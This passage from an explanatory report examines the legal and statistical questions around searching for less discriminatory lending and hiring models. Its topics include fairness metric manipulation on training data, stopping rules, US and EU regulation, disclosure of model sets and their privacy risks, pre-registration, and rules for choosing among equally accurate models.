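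The result rules out one excuse but does not supply a usable model, because the calculation includes policies that a lender could follow only if it already knew who would repay. In the example, the way to close the gap with the smallest loss is to reject 100 good borrowers from the first group, which helps nobody in the second. When a lender makes a fixed number of loans, even a better alternative mostly changes who receives them.

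### Could a firm say that the search is too hard?

Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fairer model exists at a given utility is NP-complete, even for a firm that knows everything about its population. No known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time. A firm could cite this result in court as proof that the search was impossible.

The same researchers show that this defence would be weak, because a firm with full information can efficiently find a model whose disparity is as close as it likes to the smallest possible. If a court counted only improvements above some threshold, a firm that came within that threshold of the smallest possible disparity would be safe. A plaintiff who found a much fairer model would have good evidence that the firm had not searched thoroughly. In special cases, even the exact minimum disparity can be easy to find. The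 method in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* is fast because every reversal that narrows the gap changes it by one of only two amounts, depending on the person's group.

Real firms face a more serious difficulty because they have samples instead of full information. A flexible enough model can be made to look perfect on past data. In an extreme example from Laufer and colleagues, a model approves exactly those people in the lender's development data who repaid, and approves everyone who applies after deployment. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it is worthless as a lending policy. A neural network that has memorised its training data has the same fault in a less obvious form.

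Testing on held-out data would normally reveal such a model, but the plaintiff may have seen all the data by the time of a trial. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an LDA as a model that one could reasonably *project* to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants, with a significantly smaller disparity. Judges would have to consider the proposed model's complexity and whether it comes from the same class as the original, as well as its measured results.

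They also ask which data a court should use. Suppose a lender has two models that look the same in development and deploys one. A year of applications then shows that the other would have had a smaller gap. The lender could not have known this, so the new data are a poor basis for deciding whether it did something wrong, but a good basis for deciding which model it should use from now on. A court that wants to do both may need to answer the two questions separately.

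### Gains that disappear on new applicants

Firms can fool themselves or others in the same way, a problem Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call "D-hacking". They warn that fairness improvements may not carry over to new data, and that firms can manipulate the results if regulators ask them to report improvements on training data.

A search can appear to reduce disparity when it hasn't, even if nobody cheats. Suppose that 100 retrained models all have a true gap of 10 points, and that the firm tests each one on 1,000 people from each group, with approval rates near 50 per cent. Each measured gap would have a standard error of about 2.2 points from sampling alone. If these errors were independent, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps would be about 4.4 points on average. The firm would report that it had more than halved the disparity, although the true gap among its applicants would still be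 10 points. Models tested on the same people share some of the error, so the apparent reduction is usually smaller than this.

Laufer and colleagues measured how much of the gain persists on new data. They trained 10,000 versions of each model by varying either the random seed or the training sample. They then repeatedly drew 100 of these versions, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data and tested it on another. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100. An asterisk marks a change that went in the same direction in at least 95 per cent of 2,000 repetitions.

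| Data and model | What varied | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) | Chosen model also had the smallest gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | Sample | −4.5* | −1.1 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | Sample | −1.7* | −1.9* | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | Seed | −0.6* | +1.3* | 30% |
| Adult, random forest | Sample | −1.0* | +1.2* | 37% |
| German Credit, decision tree | Sample | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.1% |
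| German Credit, logistic regression | Sample | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1.8% |
| German Credit, random forest | Seed | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4% |
| German Credit, random forest | Sample | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1.3% |

On Adult, simple retraining reduced the gap, though mostly by small amounts, and it also raised utility for random forests. On German Credit, the search achieved almost nothing and found the model with the smallest test gap hardly more often than the 1 per cent expected from picking one of the 100 models at random. That dataset is small, and its gap was tiny to begin with.

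The last column also matters for liability. Even on Adult, a firm that searched in good faith often passed over a model that turned out to be fairer. Black and colleagues suggest that a model the firm found and rejected might be evidence against the firm. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for such rejections. A court could reconcile these views by looking at what the firm's measurements showed when it made the choice. If the rejected model already looked equally accurate and clearly fairer, the firm would need to explain why it rejected that model.

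To limit the problem, Black and colleagues recommend checking disparities as rigorously as accuracy, with cross-validation or extra held-out data.

### When has a firm searched enough?

In 2022 a financial services blogger, Pace, complained that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". A firm can always train one more model, so it needs a way to show that stopping was reasonable.

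If each retraining is an independent draw from the same process, then after n models the next one is equally likely to take any place in a fairness ranking of all n + 1. Ignoring ties, its chance of being the fairest so far is therefore 1/(n + 1), or about 1 per cent after 100 models.

That figure is an average over all possible searches. A particular firm may have had bad luck with its first 100 models and still have a good chance of improving. It may also decide to stop because of the results it has seen, which ordinary confidence limits do not allow for. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, derive a limit that avoids both problems. After t models, where t is at least 2, the chance that the next one is an improvement is at most

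p(t) = 1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

With α = 0.05, this limit holds at every stage of the search at once, in at least 95 per cent of searches.

The firm also needs to know how large an improvement could be. Without further assumptions, a new model can at most remove the entire gap, so multiplying the smallest gap found so far by p(t) gives an upper limit on the expected gain from one more model. The table shows this limit for a search whose best model has a gap of 6 points.

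| Models trained | Average chance that the next is fairer | Upper limit, p(t) | Upper limit on expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 43.9% | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7.4% | 0.44 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 points |

The firm stops when the expected gain from another model can no longer justify its cost. Suppose training and testing a model costs $1,000, and the firm values each one-point reduction in the gap at $10,000. Another model is worth training only if it is expected to reduce the gap by at least 0.1 points. If the best gap stays at 6 points, the firm can stop after about 560 models. If it can also assume that very fair models are no more common than slightly less fair ones, the expected improvement is at most half the gap, and about 250 models are enough.

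Hays and colleagues take as given both the cost of training and the value of a smaller gap. The cost is easy to find out, but the value is a moral and legal question, and a firm that chose a low value could stop searching early. An outsider can at least use the record of the search to work out what value the firm's decision implied.

The guarantee holds only if the firm fixes its training procedure in advance and does not adjust it in response to earlier models, although most developers do make such adjustments. Every model the firm counts must also be accurate enough to deploy. When test data are limited, the rule further requires that chance inflate the measured results of record-breaking models at least as much, on average, as those of earlier models. Otherwise, a new model's real gain could exceed its measured gain, and the firm could stop too soon.

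Hays and colleagues tested the rule on the Adult dataset, employment data from Alabama and mortgage applications from New York. They treated each full dataset as the whole population, so they knew every model's true gap. They then drew samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each. After about 60 models, another retraining reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. The rule generally stopped tens of models later than necessary, and later still on the mortgage data and for logistic regression.

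The limit on the expected gain should fail in at most 5 per cent of searches, but it failed more often than that in 10 of 18 combinations of data and method, and in the worst case in 48 per cent of searches. None of the ten involved mortgages. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to their artificial populations, in which the condition about luck often did not hold, and they expect the condition to hold in real use. That is plausible, but until someone tests the rule on a lender's own data, a court should not treat the rule's 95 per cent guarantee as exact.

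Such a certificate also covers only the procedure the firm chose to repeat. On the mortgage data, the logistic regressions had an average accuracy of 73.4 per cent and an average gap between white and other applicants of 30.0 points (standard deviation 2.1). Gradient-boosted trees had an accuracy of 78.0 per cent and a gap of 19.4 points. A lender that kept retraining its logistic regression could have proved that more retraining was pointless and still have missed the more accurate trees with their much smaller gap. In a reasonable search, a firm should therefore try different model classes, features and targets before it tries many new seeds.

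### What the law requires now

For credit, the legal basis of the proposed duty is in doubt. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in April 2026, in a rule titled *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that took effect on 21 July. Under the new text, which NFHA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes, neutral criteria create liability only if they serve as proxies for protected characteristics and were designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on that basis. A lender that overlooks a fairer model by accident therefore does not break the law under this regulation.

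The CFPB received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the change, as the law firm Orrick noted in *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations sued in May. They argue that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, that the Supreme Court in *Griggs* read such words to cover effects, and that Congress had that case in mind. They add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The CFPB considers its interpretation the best reading of the text, and therefore saw no need to consider ECOA's purpose.

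According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and the two sides have until 12 January 2027 to finish their written arguments. In the blog's view, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second challenge on 29 October, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

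The CFPB's rule does not change the law on jobs or housing. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law, so an agency cannot repeal it. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. That Act also covers mortgages, so a mortgage lender can still face such a claim. But government enforcement has weakened. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include disparate impact liability, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). Enforcement therefore depends largely on private plaintiffs, who are least able to search for an LDA.

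Some states are moving the other way. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A national lender may therefore still have reason to search for a less discriminatory model, even if Regulation B gives it none.

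### Should there be a duty?

The Mortgage Bankers Association objects that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The same objection applies to a duty to search, since a firm can compare disparities only by looking at race or sex. The objection became stronger in 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down affirmative action in college admissions. Black and colleagues reply that the constitutional clause behind that decision does not apply directly to private firms. They add that a developer choosing between two models makes no decision about any individual because of race.

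Their reply is convincing for a firm that trains its models without using race and then compares the results. It is less convincing for a firm that trains its models to reduce a racial gap, and Black and colleagues accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. But the experiments in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* suggest that direct optimisation finds much fairer models than comparison afterwards, so a firm may have to choose between the legally safest search and the most effective one. The new wording of Regulation B makes this choice harder for lenders, because it also covers proxies designed to *advantage* a group.

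Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the models that most lenders use. Hays and colleagues estimate that they trained about four million small models for $165 of computing time. Commercial models use far more data, and staff time costs more than computing, but a few dozen retrainings and a comparison of model classes should be affordable for most firms that build their own models. Requiring a documented search, with a tolerance fixed in advance and a final test on fresh data, would add little to good development practice, but requiring firms to find the *least* discriminatory model would be unreasonable because no firm could prove that it had succeeded.

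The best argument for such a duty is that, without one, firms have a reason not to search. Searching creates a record of fairer models the firm did not use, which a plaintiff might later obtain. Liability for disparate impact offsets this only if firms fear that somebody else will find a fairer model. There is some evidence that they respond to that fear. SolasAI and BLDS, which help lenders test their models for discrimination, joined NFHA in suing the CFPB. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, but they specifically allege that lenders have cut back on their services since the CFPB changed the rule.

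## What should be disclosed about the set, and to whom?

A firm that has searched for a less discriminatory model knows how many models it trained, how their errors and gaps compared, and why it rejected the ones it did not use. Outsiders usually know none of this. The firm could share some of it with a regulator, the deployer that buys the system, the people the system scores, or the public. The table lists what the firm could disclose. A person's conflict ratio is the share of comparable models that give the minority prediction for that person.

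| What the firm discloses | Who gains most | What they could do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models tried | Regulator | Allow for luck in the reported error and gap | A thousand near-copies count as a thousand models |
| Search record, with the data, settings, error and gap of every model | Regulator | Rerun part of the search and question the final choice | Reveals business methods |
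| Range of errors and gaps | Regulator and public | See how much of the deployed model's gap was avoidable | Depends on the tolerance and on how widely the firm searched |
| Each person's conflict ratio | Deployer and affected person | Send contested cases to a human reviewer, or challenge a decision | A ratio of zero does not mean that the prediction is right |
| The models themselves | Regulator or outside auditor | Repeat the analysis and ask new questions | Can reveal training data |

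### What each recipient could do

A regulator needs to know how many models were compared, because the smallest of many measured gaps is usually due partly to luck. Knowing that the reported model was the best of 100, the regulator can ask for a test on fresh data.

The search record is more useful, because a regulator can check it. Suppose it lists the data, features, settings and random seed of every model, and the regulator retrains 20 of the listed models, chosen at random. If a tenth of the entries were false, this check would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰). It would not find models the firm had left out of the record.

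The public could make some use of the range of results. If each lender published its own gap beside the smallest gap it found among comparable models, journalists and campaigners could compare lenders. But a lender that found a fairer model would look worse than one that never searched. This would give firms one more reason not to search, unless a regulator required every lender to carry out a minimum search.

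Deployers can use conflict ratios case by case. A bank that buys a scoring system could have a loan officer decide every application with a ratio above 0.4. The provider can help the bank plan by reporting δ-ambiguity, the share of test cases above that level. If that share is 12 per cent, a bank that receives 5,000 applications can expect to review about 600. The provider can run each application through its stored models and return only the score and the ratio, without disclosing the models.

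The most useful fact for a rejected applicant is the share of comparable models that agree with the decision, and the conflict ratio leaves it out. Suppose that the bank's model rejects her and that her ratio, over 100 comparable models, is 0.1. Either 90 of the models also reject her, or 90 would approve her and the bank happens to use one of the other ten. The ratio is the same in both cases because it counts whichever side is smaller. She has a strong reason to ask for a review if only 10 per cent of the models agree with the decision, and a much weaker one if 90 per cent do. Even if she is told the share, she has to trust the provider's choice of models, since a pool of near-copies would almost always agree with the decision.

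### Does the EU AI Act already require conflict ratios?

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that supplying conflict ratios could help providers comply with the AI Act. They start from Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". The Act does not define accuracy, but when the European Commission asked for technical standards, it described accuracy as the system's capability to perform its task. It warned against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which usually means the share of correct predictions.

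Article 11 and Annex IV require the technical documentation for national authorities to include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons" as well as the overall level. Article 13 requires the instructions for deployers to cover performance regarding specific persons "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues reason that if comparable models split evenly over an applicant, such models cannot judge her reliably, however accurate they are on average. Her conflict ratio would then describe the system's performance for a specific person. Since the deployer may be the only one who knows who will apply, they want the provider to supply a tool that computes the ratio for each new case. They prefer the ratio to other ways of estimating uncertainty because it requires only retraining and works with any kind of model.

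The Act's full wording weakens this reading. In both provisions, the phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", and the paper's quotations omit the last four words. A provider that reports error rates for women, older applicants and other relevant groups could fairly claim to have complied. A lawyer could reasonably reply that "specific persons" must add something to "groups", or the legislators would have left it out. No court has had to decide the point, because the duties do not apply yet.

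Another difficulty is that a provider writes the technical documentation before it sells the system, when it cannot know who will apply. Frohnapfel and colleagues question whether a provider's figures for individuals in its test data would hold for the people a deployer later assesses. Their tool avoids this problem, but providing a tool may not count as documenting a degree of accuracy. The provider could include δ-ambiguity in the documentation, but that describes a whole dataset rather than an individual.

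A conflict ratio is the minimum share of comparable models that must be wrong about an applicant. Suppose 80 of 200 comparable models approve an applicant and 120 reject her. If she would repay, the 120 are wrong, and if she would default, the 80 are. So the provider knows that at least 40 per cent of the models, her conflict ratio, are wrong, even without knowing whether she will repay. A low ratio does not guarantee that few models are wrong, since comparable models can all make the same mistake.

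Conflict ratios therefore seem to be a defensible way to comply with the Act, but the Act does not require them. Frohnapfel and colleagues call them "one possible way" to satisfy the provisions, which is more accurate than the paper's broader statement that the Act requires reporting for specific persons. They also advise deployers to have a person review high-conflict cases, and accept that this goes beyond current law. A provider could close part of that gap by requiring the review in its instructions, because deployers must use a high-risk system as the provider intends and would probably have to carry it out.

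### When do the duties apply, and what do the standards add?

No provider has to meet these duties yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit scoring. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

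The delay kept the provisions on which the argument rests. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leave Articles 13 and 15 unchanged. Article 11 still requires the documents listed in Annex IV, although smaller firms may provide them in a simplified form. For some regulated products, the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 where other EU law protects people at least as well. A diagnostic system could therefore face different disclosure rules from a credit-scoring system.

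One amendment could give some deployers access to more than a ratio. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. A bank that retrains a purchased model might use these duties to ask for the original candidate pool, although the law does not mention candidate pools.

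In practice, much will depend on harmonised standards, which are technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies writing the standards for high-risk systems, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Legislators cited late standards as one of the problems behind the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union. CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The two bodies hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

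By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standards on transparency, human oversight and evaluation methods as still in development. After a standard is published, the European Commission assesses whether to cite it in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. Nobody can yet say whether the finished standards will require figures about individuals. The experts drafting them could settle the dispute over "specific persons" much more easily than a court could, by stating whether error rates for groups are enough.

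### What do extra models reveal about the training data?

A regulator who had the models could check most of the other disclosures, but models also carry information about the people in the training data. Hsu and colleagues examine how this information adds up. They first prove that one small decision tree can reveal only a little. The most it can reveal grows roughly in proportion to its number of leaves and only slowly with the number of features.

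By a rough count, disclosing many trees could reveal far more about the people in the training data than disclosing one. A tree with seven leaves has six splits. If each split can use any of 30 yes-or-no features, specifying all six takes about 29 bits, and the tree's shape and its seven answers add about 14. A table of 100 people with 30 such features can hold 3,000 bits, so one tree can contain only a small part of it. But 200 trees could together hold more than 8,000 bits, so this limit would no longer protect the people in the table.

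Their main theorem concerns someone who averages the predictions of several released models. For people with a particular combination of features, it limits the expected gap between the average prediction and the share of those people in the data who had the outcome. One part of the limit is the error that would remain after averaging every model in the set, which releasing more models cannot reduce. The other part comes from having only a random selection of the models. It depends on how much their predictions vary, and it shrinks to zero as the firm releases the rest.

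For example, suppose that 70 per cent of a certain kind of borrower repaid, and that 650 of the 1,000 models in the set predict repayment for them. By the theorem, the expected error of the released models' average prediction is then at most 48 percentage points with one model, 16 with ten, 7 with a hundred and 5 with all of them. The pattern leaked here is how often borrowers of that kind repay. Hsu and colleagues also show that a further model can improve the estimate only to the extent that it differs from mixtures of the models already released, so near-copies add almost nothing.

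The researchers then tested whether the records themselves could leak. They drew 100 records from each of six datasets, including COMPAS, Adult and the FICO credit data, and listed the near-optimal decision trees at a tolerance of 0.02. The sets averaged between about 6,400 and 29,400 trees. From each set they disclosed up to 200 trees, starting with the best, and measured how accurately an outsider could reconstruct the records. They ran the test five times with different random samples.

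Disclosing more trees made reconstruction more accurate. On all six datasets, trees chosen to differ from one another revealed more about the data than trees chosen to resemble the best one, and trees taken at even intervals across the set revealed more than either. The simplest tree on its own revealed less than the most complex one, as the first theorem predicts, but larger collections of simple trees revealed more than collections of the same number of complex trees.

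The results show that the danger is real for small datasets, but they do not apply directly to a large lender. A table of 100,000 borrowers with 30 yes-or-no features can hold 3 million bits, and 200 seven-leaf trees could contain only about 0.3 per cent of that. Real features are correlated, so a real table holds less information than this, but nobody could rebuild most of it from those trees. A few unusual records might still be at risk. Large neural networks can hold far more information than small trees, so the same conclusion does not apply to them.

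### Could someone tell whether a particular person was in the data?

Hsu and colleagues are more reassuring about the risk of someone finding out whether a known person was in the training data, which is a different problem from estimating patterns. Replacing one of n people changes any model's error rate by at most 1/n, and changes the lowest error rate in the class by at most 1/n. A model that was within the tolerance ε of the lowest error rate before the change is therefore within ε + 2/n of it afterwards. With 100,000 borrowers, 2/n is 0.002 percentage points, so the set is almost the same whichever borrower the lender replaces, and someone who sees it learns very little about whether a particular borrower was in the data.

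In a test on four datasets, more than 80 per cent of the near-optimal trees stayed in the set after the researchers altered 6 per cent of the records. But the argument requires a large dataset. In the reconstruction test, with 100 records, 2/n was two percentage points, as large as the whole tolerance, so the theorem gives little protection there. Anyone who can rebuild a person's record also learns that the person was in the data. In a test with small neural networks on three small datasets, disclosing more networks sometimes made it easier to tell who was in the training data, but the risk did not rise steadily with the number disclosed.

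Hsu and colleagues advise organisations to keep a varied set of models for internal use, partly so that they can switch models after a failure, and to disclose only a few representative models to outsiders. This seems sensible, and is a reason to let regulators inspect the set on the firm's premises instead of taking copies.

Conflict ratios need some of the same caution. A deployer who can request the ratio for any invented applicant can work out the pool's average prediction, which is the quantity in the theorem. This hardly matters for a lender with 100,000 borrowers, but a hospital that trained its models on a few hundred patients with a rare disease should be more careful. It could report ratios in broad bands and limit the number of requests.

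### Trade secrets and sensitive data

Firms may object that disclosure would help their competitors. The objection is weak for the number of models, the range of gaps and the conflict ratios, since a rival would learn little from them about how the models work. It is stronger for the search record, which shows what data and features a firm tried and which failed. That is a good reason to give the record to regulators but not to the public. Article 78 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025 according to European Parliament Research, requires authorities to protect the trade secrets they obtain.

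Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added, lets providers of high-risk systems use data on characteristics such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias, if no other data would do. Providers may not pass these data to anyone else, and they must delete them when the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An outside auditor who receives the candidate models therefore cannot use these data to measure their gaps between ethnic groups, so the provider has to measure every candidate's gap before deleting the data. After that, the search record may be the only evidence of how the candidates compared.

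### Registering the search in advance

A search record can be accurate in every entry and still omit models the firm would prefer not to show. Advance registration is meant to prevent this. Before training, the firm files a plan that fixes the data, the target, the features, the model classes and settings it will try, the number of runs, the tolerance and the rule for choosing a model. An auditor can later rerun the plan and check whether it leads to the model the firm chose.

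The computer scientist Joshua Kroll proposed a related principle, procedural regularity, for automated decisions. The firm commits to its procedure in advance, so that others can verify that it applied the same procedure to everyone. It can do this without revealing the procedure by publishing a short digital fingerprint of the file that contains it. The fingerprint would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

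Drug trials are a more familiar precedent. Sponsors have to plan their main statistical analysis before they see the results, because an analyst who tries enough methods will probably find one that gives a favourable answer by chance. A useless drug with a 5 per cent chance of looking effective in one analysis has a 64 per cent chance of looking effective in at least one of 20 independent analyses. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found no law or standard that requires firms to register a model search in advance, and they conclude that other forms of disclosure can fail to reveal a self-serving choice of model.

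Registration works best for a single analysis. For example, an expert witness who uses a model to assess whether an employer's hiring practices put women at a disadvantage has one dataset, one question and one report. Writing the plan takes little work, and the other side can hold the witness to it.

A lender may replace its model every few months because new data arrive, a data supplier stops offering a feature, or a recession changes what the lender wants to predict. It would have to amend its registered plan so often that the plan would no longer constrain it much, but a plan it could not amend might delay the repair of a harmful fault. The lender could still register the parts that rarely change, such as the tolerance, the measure of disparity and the rule for choosing among candidates, and file each later change with a date and a reason. It should also keep every version of the model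 it has used, because otherwise it might defend a disputed decision with a model that did not exist when it made the decision.

The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because a drug company plans its analysis before the patients' results exist, while a lender already has its data. The lender can try many searches in private and register the one whose result it likes. Registration constrains such a lender only if the final test uses people whose data it could not have seen, such as next quarter's applicants. The lender could measure the gap in their approval rates almost at once, but it might have to wait a year or more to learn who defaults.

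Registration also does not widen a narrow search. A lender could register a search of only logistic regressions and follow its plan exactly, even where another model class would have served it better, as on the New York mortgage data. To prevent this, a regulator would have to read the plan before the search began and object that it covered only one class.

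## Which model, or combination of models, should decide?

A bank that registers its search in advance has to say how it will choose among the models that pass. Suppose 100 comparably accurate models pass and 60 of them would approve an applicant, but the bank uses one of the 40 that reject her. Since the bank cannot justify that choice by accuracy, Black and colleagues want firms to document another reason for using one model, or for combining several in a particular way.

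The bank might answer that it doesn't owe her such a reason. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that nobody is entitled to have an employer choose one model over an equally accurate one. Kim uses this point to defend employers who adopt a fairer model, since a candidate who would have got the job under the old model hasn't lost anything he was entitled to. By the same reasoning, the bank's applicant isn't entitled to be judged by one of the 60 models that favour her.

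### Does an arbitrary rejection wrong the applicant?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended a similar answer in 2022. They asked what a rejected borrower could mean by calling a lender's decision arbitrary. An algorithm follows rules and gives the same application the same result each time, so a lender who uses one is not acting on a whim. The borrower could still complain that the tool serves the lender's aims badly, but Creel and Hellman reply that lenders don't owe it to borrowers to pursue profit efficiently. On this view, a single arbitrary rejection wrongs nobody unless the lender breaks a promise about its criteria or decides based on race or sex.

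Creel and Hellman think this changes when the same arbitrary rule operates everywhere. Suppose 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 20 per cent of them. The lenders make 100,000 wrongful rejections whether or not they share a model. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject only about 32 people (0.2⁵ × 100,000). If they use the same model, all five reject the same 20,000, who then cannot borrow at all. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of credit or work to this extent needs a strong justification, and that an arbitrary rule has none. They recommend choosing at random among equally good models. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), they would even make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending.

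Black and colleagues disagree about the single lender. Congress intended the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 to protect consumers from "inaccurate or arbitrary information", whether or not another lender would approve them. American lenders must also explain each refusal, partly because having to give reasons should make them decide more carefully. This support is modest, since Black and colleagues concede that the law usually requires lenders to explain the decision but not to justify the method behind it.

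*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* questions the other half of the argument. It warns against condemning shared algorithms by analogy with monoculture in farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop grown from one variety. One of the three objections it weighs concerns agency. A single rule can make it harder for people to work towards a better result, but it can also make it easier for them to game the system without becoming better candidates.

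Creel and Hellman's view is persuasive for a private lender with many competitors, but much less so for a prison service or a benefits agency, because people cannot turn to a different one. By Creel and Hellman's own standard, an arbitrary rule there already operates at full scale.

### Choosing one model for a reason

A resolution rule turns conflicting predictions into one decision. The table shows what six such rules would do for two applicants.

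| Resolution rule | Applicant whom 60 of 100 models approve | Applicant whom 10 of 100 models approve |
|---|---|---|
| Use one model, chosen by a second criterion | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Majority vote | Approved | Rejected |
| Draw a random model for each applicant | 60% chance of approval | 10% chance of approval |
| Send conflict ratios above 0.3 to a person | A loan officer decides | Rejected |
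| Correct the models until they agree | Depends on the corrected predictions | Depends on the corrected predictions |
| Take the most favourable prediction | Approved | Approved |

The simplest rule is to use the near-optimal model that does best on a criterion other than accuracy, such as the gap between groups. Black and colleagues' meta-rule works this way when only one model passes it. The bank can give a reason for its choice that an auditor can check, and it still runs only one model. A search for a less discriminatory algorithm applies this rule.

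The reason explains the bank's choice of model, but it may not satisfy the applicant, because she might have got the loan under a model with only a slightly larger gap. Black and colleagues describe a similar problem with explanations. Even if a lender favours the model whose reasons for refusal most people can act on, a particular applicant might have found another model's reasons easier to act on.

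Adding a second criterion can also make the remaining models disagree more about individuals. *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023) shows that this can happen when methods optimise only for accuracy and group fairness, even as the usual fairness figures look good.

### Voting and averaging

In the earlier example, three models were each wrong about a different two of ten applicants. A majority vote among them is right about all ten, because the two correct models outvote the one that is wrong. If all three are wrong about the same two applicants, the vote is wrong about them too.

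Black and colleagues show that the majority vote is the predictor that disagrees least, on average, with a model drawn at random from the set. They recommend it for central authorities, especially governments, which have a special legal duty to decide consistently. A rejected applicant can at least learn that most comparable models gave the same result. This is a good answer if 90 of 100 models reject the applicant, but a poor one if only 51 do.

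Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that a vote among a few models can itself be unstable. If 55 per cent of all near-optimal models would approve an applicant, a vote among five randomly drawn models would still reject her about 41 per cent of the time, and a vote among 101 would reject her about 16 per cent of the time.

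Voting does not reliably improve accuracy either. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, trained several types of model on four datasets and kept the 25 with the best Brier scores on validation data. The table shows how each rule's accuracy differed from that of averaging the 25 predicted probabilities. The differences are percentages of the accuracy of averaging, and are themselves averaged over ten runs. Reconciliation, in the last row, means correcting models until they agree.

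| Rule | Adult (income) | COMPAS (reoffending) | Folktables (mobility) | Folktables (travel time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random model for each person | −0.95% | −3.29% | −1.17% | −4.16% |
| Majority vote | +0.07% | +0.12% | −0.76% | −0.54% |
| Single model with the best validation accuracy | +0.37% | +0.43% | −0.06% | +2.61% |
| Pairwise reconciliation | +0.28% | −0.73% | +0.99% | +2.58% |

The best single model matched or beat voting on every dataset, so the reason to use voting has to be stability. On the travel data, a randomly chosen model was more than 6 per cent less accurate than the best one. Some of the 25 models would therefore fail a strict accuracy tolerance, which makes random choice look worse than it would among equally accurate models.

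### Leaving it to chance

If the bank draws a model at random for each applicant, anyone whom at least one good model would accept has some chance of acceptance. Creel and Hellman like this feature, and add that every acceptance is still based on a model's favourable prediction. Black and colleagues think the rule is best suited to frequent, low-stakes decisions. For example, if 70 per cent of models predict that someone prefers credit card advertisements and 30 per cent predict car advertisements, a website can show the two in those proportions.

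Loans are a harder case, because two people with identical files could get opposite answers. Rejected applicants could also keep reapplying. An applicant with a 60 per cent chance of approval would succeed within three attempts 94 per cent of the time, and even one with a 10 per cent chance would succeed within ten attempts 65 per cent of the time. To prevent this, the bank would have to store each applicant's draw and reuse it.

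Alternatively, the bank could draw one model at random and use it for everyone. This closely resembles what developers do now when they accept whatever model a random seed produces. Black and colleagues distinguish the two by calling a choice arbitrary if nobody considered it and random if someone deliberately left it to chance. A rejected applicant may see little difference, but if an auditor watches the draw, the bank cannot have picked its model in order to exclude anyone.

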